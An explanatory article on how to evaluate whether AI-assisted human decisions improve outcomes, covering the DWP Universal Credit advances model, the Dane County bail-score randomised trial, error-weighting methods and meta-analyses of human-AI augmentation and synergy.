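# Does AI help people make better decisions? How to assess it, and how human review fails

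## What is a human in the loop, and what is that person there to do?

A human in the loop is a person who must act before an AI system's output takes effect. For example, radiologists read scans that software has already marked, recruiters work through lists that software has ranked, and benefits officials rule on claims that software has scored for fraud. They make AI-assisted decisions, meaning decisions that a person makes or approves after seeing an AI system's output about the case. The reviewer is the person who sees the output and can accept, change or reject it, and an override is a final decision that departs from the output. Many laws call for a human in the loop. But Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) observe in the law review article *Humans in the Loop* that even policymakers who want one rarely specify what that person should accomplish, and unless they do, nobody can tell whether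 adding one has helped.

### One payment, step by step

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people. The first payment takes some weeks to arrive, so new claimants can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid out 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the financial year 2024–25. It screens the requests with a machine-learning model. The DWP's December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the process.

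When someone asks for an advance, the benefit system passes the details of the claim to the model, which estimates the probability of fraud in real time. The department trained the model on the characteristics of earlier claims and on how those advances turned out. The department's fairness assessment of July 2025, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), shows that the money usually goes out the same day if neither the model nor any other fraud control flags the request. A high-risk request goes to a DWP employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines it. Approval typically means payment one day later. A claimant who is refused can appeal or ask again, and the underlying benefit claim continues separately.

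The employee does not see the score or learn that the model sent the case. The department also mixes in randomly chosen requests that the model rated low-risk, so that receiving a file is weaker evidence against the claimant. Most reviewers get more information than this. For example, staff at the American child-welfare hotline studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) see a risk score for the family while they decide how to handle the report.

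The DWP describes its "ultimate safeguard" as a human decision in every case, with no automated decision-making by the model. That is true of refusals, but by the department's own account, it automatically approves requests that raise no flag. A person therefore reviews an honest claimant's request if it is flagged, but nobody reviews a fraudulent request with a low score unless another control or the random sample catches it.

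### Three arrangements

People use "human in the loop" loosely, for systems that give the person very different roles. In an advisory arrangement, the AI advises and a person decides, as on the child-welfare hotline. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this person to a gate, because the process produces no decision without the person's contribution.

In a veto arrangement, the AI decides and a person can step in. This is commonly called "human on the loop", and Baum and Laux compare the person to a switch. An older scale of automation places approval and veto at adjacent levels. At the lower level, the computer acts only if the human approves. At the next, it acts unless the human objects within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that this small step gives the human a different kind of role. If the person is busy, for example, nothing happens under an approval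 rule, but the AI's decision goes through under a veto rule. Someone who only reads the logs at the end of the week has even less power, because they can change how the system behaves in future but cannot stop a decision that has already taken effect.

An approval step still counts as a gate if the person approves everything. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* therefore treats position and competence as separate questions, since the person also needs information, ability and authority. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) extends the point to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps, and concludes that a gate provides no oversight if people approve outputs as a matter of routine. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving them without a review that could have led to a different decision.

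In a referral arrangement, the AI passes only some cases to a person, as the Universal Credit model does. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this arrangement for American food benefits. A caseworker makes a preliminary decision, a large language model checks the whole file for contradictions and wrong sums, and an experienced reviewer looks only at the problems the model flags. Even a conscientious reviewer therefore never sees the errors it misses. The simulation assumes that review corrects 80% of the real errors that reach the reviewer. If the model found 70% of the errors, the whole process would correct 56% of all errors.

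A referral system determines which cases people review, and it may refer the wrong ones. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that systems will refer their atypical cases. Even a system that registers high uncertainty about a case will not refer it unless its designers built in a way to do so.

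One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks a route that the driver may overrule, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for the driver to object.

### The reviewer's jobs

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for putting a human in the loop. Some have nothing to do with better decisions, such as slowing a system down or preserving somebody's job. Four of the nine come up often in medicine, courts and public administration.

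The most obvious reason to put a human in the loop is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system, MIDAS, that without human involvement accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began to seize their wages and tax refunds when they didn't reply. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Accusations in cases a human had reviewed were wrong far less often, but still 44% of the time.

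A reviewer may also weigh circumstances that are not in the system's data. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of an operation by assuming that blood transfusions are available. Its estimate is sound for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one. Real cases are less clear-cut. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a GroupLens researcher describes sitting beside a social worker who was looking at a report of neglect. Old records showed that both parents had had drug problems. Those records were out of date, but the newer information was mixed. A visit had found that the house was clean, the mother had been sober for a year and the father had a job, but he said he was using drugs again.

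The third job is to treat the affected person with respect. The strong form of this argument is that a decision about someone's life is more humane simply because a human made it. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker form easier to accept, in which having a human involved matters because it lets the affected person tell their side, hear reasons and contest the result. The fourth job is to bear responsibility for the outcome.

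In practice, a person can do one of these jobs without doing the others. When the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another vessel in 2017 and ten sailors died, the helmsmen had not noticed that control of the steering had moved to another station, because the notice on the screen was in tiny type. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the same navigation system to its destroyers. The captain had answered for the accident, but much of what had caused it stayed in service. The researcher M. C. Elish calls a person in the captain's position a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the people who chose it.

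In the Universal Credit arrangement, hiding the score protects the employee's independent judgment, which should help with catching the model's errors, but it also means the employee cannot tell a claimant why the department singled out the request. Reviewers' success at correcting bias also varies by setting. The child-welfare workers in the GroupLens account narrowed the racial gap that the algorithm alone would have produced. By contrast, EDPS reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first.

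### The broken leg

Letting a person overrule a system that is usually better can still be useful when the person knows a decisive fact that the system leaves out. The classic argument for this comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl. In the 1950s he compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas did as well or better nearly every time, but he allowed an exception. Suppose a formula with a good record predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare, so anyone who knows that the professor broke his leg that morning should ignore it and predict that he will stay at home.

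Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, state the exception formally. Let *x* mean that a patient has a disease, *a* that the algorithm's answer is yes, and *h* that the doctor's answer is yes. Broken-leg cases exist if

Pr(*x* ∧ ¬*a* ∧ *h*) > 0 and Pr(¬*x* ∧ *a* ∧ ¬*h*) > 0.

The condition is that the doctor sometimes recognises a disease that the algorithm misses, and sometimes clears a healthy patient whom the algorithm wrongly flags as ill. Both can be true even if the algorithm is more accurate than the doctor on both sick and healthy patients. The condition is weak because the doctor could catch some of the algorithm's errors but may still not overrule it at the right times.

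In an invented example, a formula gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and a doctor gets 800. They disagree on 180 cases, and the doctor is right in 40 of those. If the doctor overrode the formula in only those 40 cases, the total right would rise to 940. If the doctor also overrode it in 60 cases where it was right, the total would fall to 880, which is worse than using the formula alone. Meehl worried that clinicians would treat too many cases as broken-leg exceptions to the formula.

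Evidence from child protection gives some support to human judgment. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that hotline staff followed the risk score less often when a technical glitch had made it wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, children whom the algorithm scored as high-risk but workers chose not to investigate came to about as much harm as the average in the control group. The workers may have known something reassuring about these children, but the result would look much the same if the high scores carried little information. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores, and when they departed from a score they said the algorithm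 put too much weight on history and on particular risk factors. This is broken-leg reasoning, but anyone can give such a reason after the fact, and we cannot tell from the transcripts alone whether the caseworkers were right.

### Counting errors

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. Measuring it requires knowing the right answer, and often the only answer on file is another person's opinion. The DWP counts a referral as correct if the employee then refused the advance, so an employee who wrongly refuses an honest claimant improves the model's measured performance.

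A false positive is a false alarm, such as an honest request that the system flags as fraud. A false negative is a miss, such as a fraud that it lets through. How many of each to expect depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing being looked for is. If 2% of 10,000 requests are fraudulent, a tool that flags 80% of the frauds and 5% of the honest requests will catch 160 frauds, miss 40, and raise 490 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its flags will be right. Its accuracy is 94.7%, lower than the 98% that a tool would score if it never flagged anything. If the base rate fell to 0.5%, only about 7% of the first tool's flags would be right, even though the tool had not changed.

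False alarms waste money and cause trouble. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) that a Housing Benefit algorithm had led to about £4.4 million of needless checks. False alarms can also affect some groups more than others. In the Universal Credit figures, the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, while employees refused about the same proportion of referrals in both groups. Honest non-UK claimants therefore faced a check more than twice as often as honest UK claimants. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), after receiving assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. The disparity can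 exist even so, because other details of a claim may correlate with nationality.

Michigan's error rates of 93% and 44% do not prove that human review halved the errors, because the cases that reached a person may have been different from the start. Random assignment solves this problem. If a lottery decides which cases get the AI's advice, or which get a reviewer, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a large enough difference in results must come from the advice or the review.

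Studies also measure results on different scales, such as correct diagnoses or exam points. To compare them, researchers calculate a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results spread. If reviewers average 70 points alone and 74 with AI, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.4. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but readers can't tell from the effect size alone whether four points matter to anyone.

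An average of this kind can hide two opposite mistakes. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong. In a mammogram study that EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 images with AI suggestions, and their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was incorrect. This is automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. Underreliance is rejecting the AI when it is right. For example, a doctor overlooks a fracture, sees that the software has marked it, and dismisses the mark as a shadow.

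## How can one test whether an AI system improves people's decisions?

Anyone who tests whether an AI system improves decisions has to choose what to compare it with, whose results to count and how much each kind of error matters. These choices can determine the conclusion, so it is best to make them before seeing the results.

### Better than what, for whom and at what cost?

The most obvious test is to compare people who see the AI's output with similar people who don't. An organisation that could automate the decision should also test how well the AI does alone. Often the new system replaces an older tool, in which case the comparison group should use the old tool, because that is what the organisation would otherwise be using.

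In 2014, Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula that scores how likely an arrested person is to miss court or commit a new crime if released before trial. According to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, the county then released more defendants without an increase in missed court appointments or new charges. But the county had previously used a different risk assessment, and it changed other policies when it adopted the PSA. The result therefore compares one package of tools and policies with another, and does not show how judges would have done without a score.

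The person who uses an AI system is often not the person affected by the result. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give the example of an alert that tells a doctor a patient needs attention. The doctor sees the alert, but the patient's health is the outcome that matters. If patients do no better, the alert may still have been correct, and doctors may have ignored it because of how it was delivered. The organisation's interests can also differ from those of doctors and patients, as when a hospital is happy with software that helps doctors read scans faster even if their diagnoses stay the same.

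It matters how harmful each kind of error is, because a system can reduce one kind and increase another. In an invented example, doctors examine 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer.

| | Missed cancers | False alarms | Total errors | Total cost if a miss counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 30 | 40 | 70 | 190 |
| Doctors with AI | 15 | 80 | 95 | 155 |

The AI increased the total number of errors, but it did more good than harm if a missed cancer is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Measuring accuracy means treating both errors as equally bad, which is also a judgement, and probably a poor one in cancer screening. When people disagree about how to weight the errors, an evaluator can report the break-even ratio and let readers apply their own weights.

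### Augmentation and synergy

Researchers call it augmentation when people with AI do better than people alone, and synergy when they also do better than the AI alone. Many papers call synergy complementarity. Let *L*(H), *L*(AI) and *L*(H+AI) be the average loss from errors made by people alone, by the AI alone and by people with the AI. Augmentation means that *L*(H+AI) < *L*(H), and synergy means that *L*(H+AI) is also lower than *L*(AI).

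Augmentation and synergy can differ widely. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked at questions on which an AI had low confidence. People alone got 28.4% of them right, the AI alone got 37.7%, and people with the AI's help got 38.3%. Augmentation, the gain over people alone, was almost ten percentage points, but synergy, the gain over the AI alone, was only 0.6. People improved mainly by adopting the AI's correct suggestions, not by catching its mistakes. Someone who saw only the ten-point gain might wrongly conclude that people had added a lot to the AI's answers.

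Which test is right depends on what the organisation could do instead. If it could let the AI decide alone, it should test for synergy, because otherwise it is paying people to make decisions no better than the AI's. If the law bars full automation, it should test for augmentation, which means checking whether the AI helps the people who must decide anyway. The Harvard statistician Kosuke Imai (2025), in the talk *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, notes that accountability can be a reason to keep people in charge even when they decide less well. It is still useful to measure how well the AI does alone. If people with the AI do much worse than that, they are rejecting a lot of good advice, and better training or a better interface might help.

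Synergy can also disappear as an AI improves. In the mathematical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), synergy is possible only if an AI becomes good enough to help people before it becomes good enough to replace them. The range of AI capability that allows synergy narrows as the AI's information overlaps more with what people already know. A team might therefore achieve synergy with one version of a system and lose it with the next, even though the team's decisions had improved.

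### Synergy as evidence

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that it is better to treat synergy between people and AI as evidence that a way of making decisions is reliable. Researchers often treat it as the standard the two should meet together.

Synergy has several weaknesses as a standard. A bad doctor and a bad AI can achieve it by performing slightly better together, even if the resulting decisions are still bad. An average gain can hide worse results for some groups of patients. Calculating synergy requires knowing the right answers, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to trust the AI about a current patient. A software update may also eliminate the synergy. Finally, the standard doesn't account for the size or cost of the gain.

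Ferrario and colleagues draw instead on reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A patient deciding whether to accept a dermatologist's AI-assisted diagnosis cannot check it, but can ask whether diagnoses made this way are usually right. If the dermatologist and the AI have often done better together than either alone, that is a reason to think that working together corrects some of their errors. The patient can also ask whether the clinic tested the system on similar patients, trained the dermatologist to recognise its failures and keeps checking it after updates.

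Reliable decisions do not require synergy either. If an AI never made a mistake, no team could do better than it, but a doctor who passed on its answers would still give patients reliable diagnoses.

Ferrario and colleagues account for costs by defining a net gain, Δ − λ*c*. Δ is the improvement over the better of the person and the AI, *c* is the cost of working together, and λ is the improvement the organisation demands for each unit of cost. They imagine a forensic examiner who uses speaker-recognition software to compare robbery calls with interviews of suspects. The examiner and the software usually agree, so combining them helps only slightly, and each extra check takes scarce time and must stand up in court. Suppose 100 hours of extra work prevent five errors, but the laboratory wants at least one error prevented for every ten hours. The net gain is 5 − 10 = −5, so the time would be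 better spent on other cases.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) concludes, by contrast, that synergy should be an explicit engineering goal, measured by how much the human and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. The two positions are close in practice. This gain is a sensible target for engineers. But a regulator who required it by law would have to reject the doctor with the perfect AI and approve the bad doctor with the bad one, and Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators against such a rule.

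### Hiding the advice at random

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to randomise whether a decision-maker sees the AI's advice, while leaving every decision to the human. In its example, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail.

A computer produces a recommendation for every case, and a random draw determines whether the judge sees it. The judge then decides as usual. Later, the researchers look up what happened to the people the judge released on a signature bond.

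For this to work, the cases that come with a recommendation must be chosen at random, and every kind of case must have some chance of being in either group. A well-run experiment guarantees both. The recommendation must also have no effect on what the arrested person does except through the judge's decision. This condition would fail if, for example, a judge told people that a computer had rated them dangerous and they behaved differently as a result. Showing the judge a recommendation in one case must also not affect the judge's decisions in other cases.

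The researchers do not need to know the judge's reasons for a decision. This is a great advantage because judges respond to unrecorded things, such as how someone behaves in the courtroom.

### The errors nobody can see

A judge setting bail can make two kinds of mistake. One is a mistaken release, where someone gets a signature bond and then commits a crime. The other is needless bail, where the judge demands cash from someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond. Researchers can identify mistaken releases from records, but not needless bail, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done otherwise.

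This is the selective labels problem, in which people cannot observe what would have happened if they had made the other decision. It arises in many other settings. For instance, a bank never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid a loan.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the *change* in needless bail is measurable even though its total is not. Call people "safe" if they would commit no new crime on a signature bond. A safe person gets either a signature bond or needless bail, so in each group:

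needless bail = all safe people − safe people released on a signature bond

Because chance determined the groups, the share of safe people is the same in both, apart from random variation. Nobody knows what that share is, but it cancels when we subtract one group from the other:

change in needless bail = safe people released without the score − safe people released with the score

Court records contain both numbers on the right. Here is an invented example.

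| Per 1,000 hearings | Judge does not see the score | Judge sees the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 190 | 170 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 560 | 550 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 280 |

With the score, the judge makes 20 fewer mistaken releases. The judge also releases ten fewer safe people, so needless bail rises by ten. On balance, the score prevents ten mistakes per 1,000 hearings, however many safe people there are. If there are 700, needless bail rises from 140 to 150, and if there are 800, it rises from 240 to 250.

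The general formula includes the costs. Let *Z* = 1 if the judge sees the score, *D* = 0 if the judge grants a signature bond, and *Y* = 1 if the person commits a new crime. Let ℓ be the cost of one needless bail if a mistaken release costs 1. The score changes the average cost of errors by

[Pr(*Y*=1, *D*=0 | *Z*=1) − Pr(*Y*=1, *D*=0 | *Z*=0)] − ℓ × [Pr(*Y*=0, *D*=0 | *Z*=1) − Pr(*Y*=0, *D*=0 | *Z*=0)].

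In the example this comes to −0.02 + 0.01ℓ. The score is therefore worth showing if needless bail is less than twice as bad as a mistaken release, and harmful if it is more than twice as bad. (One intermediate line in the journal article has a sign the wrong way round, but the final formula is correct.)

The method is based only on what people would do if released on a signature bond, a limitation Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge. If someone would commit a crime on a signature bond, the method counts cash bail as the right decision, even if the person would pay the bail and commit the same crime.

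### The Dane County trial

The researchers applied this method to a trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA gives each arrested person two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and adds a warning flag if the risk of violent crime is high. It uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. Another formula turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

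The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. The judge decided 943 without the score and 948 with it. The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the score and 75.5% with it. When the two differed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision.

The judge followed the score more often but did not become more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in mistaken releases, needless bail or the two combined. In an earlier version of the article (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024), they also report no significant change when they count missed court dates or violent crimes instead of all new crimes. The estimates are fairly precise, but they cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method. Even so, they are a reason not to treat agreement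 with an AI as a sign of better decisions.

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion. It found that the score changed decisions. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, 45% got a signature bond when the court had the score, compared with 58% when it did not. But 28% of people in the group with scores committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, time in jail before the case ended, and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

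Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. First, the score predicted poorly, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. Second, bail may have had little effect on crime or court attendance. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not if they had to post bail. If so, even a perfect score could not have achieved much. Much of the cash bail that Ben-Michael and colleagues' method counts as correct may not have prevented any crime or missed court date.

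The prosecution and defence lawyers saw the score too, so the trial tested the effect of giving it to the judge and the lawyers together. This makes it harder to be sure that the score affected defendants only through the judge's decision. For example, a defence lawyer who saw a high score might have warned the client to be especially careful about turning up to court.

The county expanded its use of the score before the results were in, when the researchers still had two years of follow-up left. In December 2019, Clark-Bernhardt announced in the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that, starting in January, the county would produce scores for all eligible defendants in custody.

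### Would the score do better alone?

The PSA never decided a case by itself in this trial, but the researchers knew what it would have recommended in each case. When the judge and the PSA agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect the comparison.

In the group without scores, the judge and the PSA disagreed in 284 cases. In 195 of these, the judge granted a signature bond where the PSA would have called for cash, so court records show which was right. Suppose, for illustration, that 49 of the 195 people committed a new crime, which is about the average rate in the trial. The judge was then right 146 times and the PSA 49 times, a lead of 97 for the judge. In the other 89 cases, the judge required cash and the PSA would not have, so nobody knows what those people would have done on a signature bond. The judge's lead would shrink to 8 if the PSA was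 right about all of them and grow to 186 if the judge was, so on these numbers the judge did better either way.

Researchers call such limits bounds. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated them from the actual outcomes, used both groups to narrow them and allowed for chance. They found that the PSA alone would have led to substantially more needless bail than the judge, with no clear difference in mistaken releases. Which is better overall again depends on how bad each kind of error is. For new crimes, the judge was the better choice if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. The 2024 version gives a ratio of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. Below these ratios, the data do not show which is better. For example, they give no answer for someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as needless bail, which is a ratio of 0.1. The PSA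 alone was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

They also looked for the types of cases in which judges should see the score. They found a benefit only in cases where the person had both a fairly high score and the warning flag for violence. Showing the score only in those cases would reduce the error rate by about one percentage point.

The same data can test an AI that had no part in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open language model, the facts used by the PSA, and the model's recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions. Llama 3 is far behind today's models, so we can infer little from this about how they would do. But to repeat the comparison with a newer model, researchers need only its recommendations in the same cases, not another trial.

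### What can go wrong with an experiment

In Dane County, a real judge decided real cases, but many other experiments ask people recruited online to play a judge or a doctor. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) points out that these people usually take part for money, and that it is hard to reproduce the stakes of a real decision with a small payment. Someone who earns the same amount for every answer has a good reason to accept whatever the AI suggests. A real doctor has more reason to be careful but may also have a long queue of patients, so it is not obvious which of them will check the AI more closely.

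Participants may also lack the information they need to do well. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, imagine a study of whether people rely too much on an AI that predicts flight delays. Participants see some facts about a flight, the AI's prediction and its confidence, and choose whether to book. They start with $10 and lose 50 cents each time they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. But the researchers don't tell them how common delays are or make clear what the AI's confidence percentage is a probability of. Even a perfectly rational person could not work out the best choice, so researchers who concluded that participants relied on the AI too much would be blaming them for not using information they never had.

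A good decision can have a bad outcome. If the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, taking an umbrella can be sensible even if the day turns out dry. Hullman and colleagues therefore compare people's choices with the best choice they could have made with the information they had.

They checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021 and found that their standard applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best choice in at least one version of the task. At least 25 judged the answers by a different rule from the one that determined participants' pay, and 14 paid a flat fee. The sample is several years old, so newer studies may be better. The older studies can still provide evidence about whether AI helps. If a study randomly gives some people an AI and they get more answers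 right, the AI probably helped, even if the instructions were incomplete. But such a study cannot establish that the people without the AI reasoned badly.

Randomising case by case, as in Dane County, creates a different problem. A judge who sees the score in half of all cases may learn from it and decide differently in the other half too. Those cases no longer show how the judge would have decided without ever seeing a score. The judge may also treat the score differently after seeing it every day for a year. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. They note that an earlier analysis of the Dane County data found no evidence that one case affected the next, but that the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

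They recommend measuring four effects. The immediate effect is the change in results when people use the AI for the first time. The habituation effect is the further change that comes from having used it all along. Together these make up the global effect, which is the difference between always having the AI and never having it. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it, and a negative value means that using the AI has made people worse at deciding without it. Suppose an AI raises doctors' accuracy by six points on the first day, but after six months they have stopped checking its answers, which lowers their accuracy by eight points. The global effect is a loss of two points, which a one-day trial would have missed.

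To measure these effects, Wang and Baiocchi would randomise decision-makers rather than cases. Some would always have the AI, some would never have it, and others would gain or lose it at different times. A trial with ten time periods needs at least 20 decision-makers, and preferably more, so the design is unlikely to suit a court with only a few judges. Researchers who want only the global effect can measure it more efficiently by giving the AI to half of the decision-makers throughout and to the rest not at all.

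Experiments may also underestimate what experienced people could achieve with AI if participants aren't told whether their answers were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people need this feedback to learn when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. In many jobs, though, feedback is incomplete. For example, a judge may find out that a release was a mistake, but will never find out that bail was unnecessary.

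Finally, the outcome researchers measure may be a poor proxy for the one they care about. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, because the police miss many offences and sometimes arrest innocent people. The DWP has a similar problem when it uses employees' refusals to measure how well its Universal Credit model works. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because the measure is equally faulty in both groups. If a score made judges better at predicting arrests but no better at predicting crime, a randomised trial that measured arrests would still show an improvement.

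## Do people with AI decide better than people or AI alone?

On average, people who use AI do better than people alone, which is called augmentation. But they do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better, so experiments tend not to find synergy. The results vary widely and come mostly from laboratory tasks. Some real services have improved after adopting AI, while others have hardly changed.

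### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 papers in a meta-analysis, a weighted average of the results of many experiments. They included only peer-reviewed papers in English that reported an original experiment in which people worked on a task with generative AI. Each paper also had to measure how well people did the task alone and give enough statistics to calculate an effect size. They excluded experiments with simple predictive models and papers that measured only how people felt about using the AI.

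AI agents did almost all the work. They started with 1,759 papers, followed citations until they had 15,495, and used titles and abstracts to narrow these down to 2,403. After looking for the full texts, they kept 420 papers. These contained 1,955 effect sizes because many experiments test several versions of a system or several measures of success. These totals are from 26 October 2026 and will change, because the agents repeat the search on a schedule.

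People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*, which corrects for small samples; 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a gain of about five points.

Few researchers had tested the AI alone, so only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, could be used to test for synergy. In these, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). On the same test, they would score three and a half points lower. These experiments may not be typical. For example, researchers may be more likely to test an AI alone if they expect it to do well.

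The same team had done an earlier meta-analysis by hand. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 370, from 74 papers | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
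| Compared with people alone | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
| Compared with the better of the two | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 |
| Dividing the task between people and AI | No clear effect | More augmentation and more synergy |
| Explanations from the AI | No clear effect | More augmentation |

The two meta-analyses share almost no experiments, so the second is good evidence that the pattern also holds for generative AI. But we can't conclude that augmentation or synergy has declined, because the confidence intervals overlap and the inclusion rules changed.

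### How far to trust the averages

More than 90% of the variation in the 2026 results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Some systems therefore help much more than the average, and others may do harm. The average also combines speed, accuracy and creative quality. A hospital considering a diagnostic tool therefore cannot use the average of 0.53 to predict how much the tool will help its doctors.

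The direction of both results seems more certain than their size. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight experiments with unusual results from the synergy analysis, the loss shrank from 0.35 to 0.20. Removing 49 of the 451 experiments from the augmentation analysis reduced the gain from 0.53 to 0.45. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A standard method for estimating the number of missing studies found none, but it is not reliable enough to rule them out.

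The test for synergy is also a little too strict. If people and AI are equally good at a task, one of them will usually score higher by luck in a given experiment, and the test uses that higher score as its baseline.

The agents could also have made mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and an AI model from a different company checked another 30. The second model agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and it found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. But even if 10% of the papers contained such an error, a sample of 30 would include none of them about one time in 24. Two AI models may also make the same mistake. The researchers call their work a sanity check and want larger, independent audits.

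### When people add something

In both meta-analyses, how well people and AI did together depended a lot on which was better at the task alone. In the 2024 data, when people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by *g* = 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by *g* = 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. The last two columns below are calculations added for comparison. One gives the score people would get by tossing a coin to choose between their own answer and the AI's. The other gives the score they would get by always choosing the right answer when either they or the AI had it, assuming that people and the AI make mistakes independently.

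| | People alone | AI alone | Together | Coin toss | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 64% | 88% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 77% | 95% |

With the AI's help, people scored 14 points higher on the hotel reviews than they did alone, but they would have scored 18 points higher by accepting all its answers. On the birds, people with the AI's help scored nine points higher than they did alone and 17 points higher than the AI. People and AI together could have done better than either alone on both tasks, but they did so only on the birds, where people were good at the task themselves.

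Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. There may also be a simpler reason. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision, so someone who ignored the AI would score the same as they would alone. If people are better than the AI, they match the baseline without its help, and a little good advice is enough to produce synergy. If the AI is better, they have to accept a lot of its advice just to match it.

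Augmentation follows the opposite pattern. In both meta-analyses, people gained more over working alone when the AI was the stronger side.

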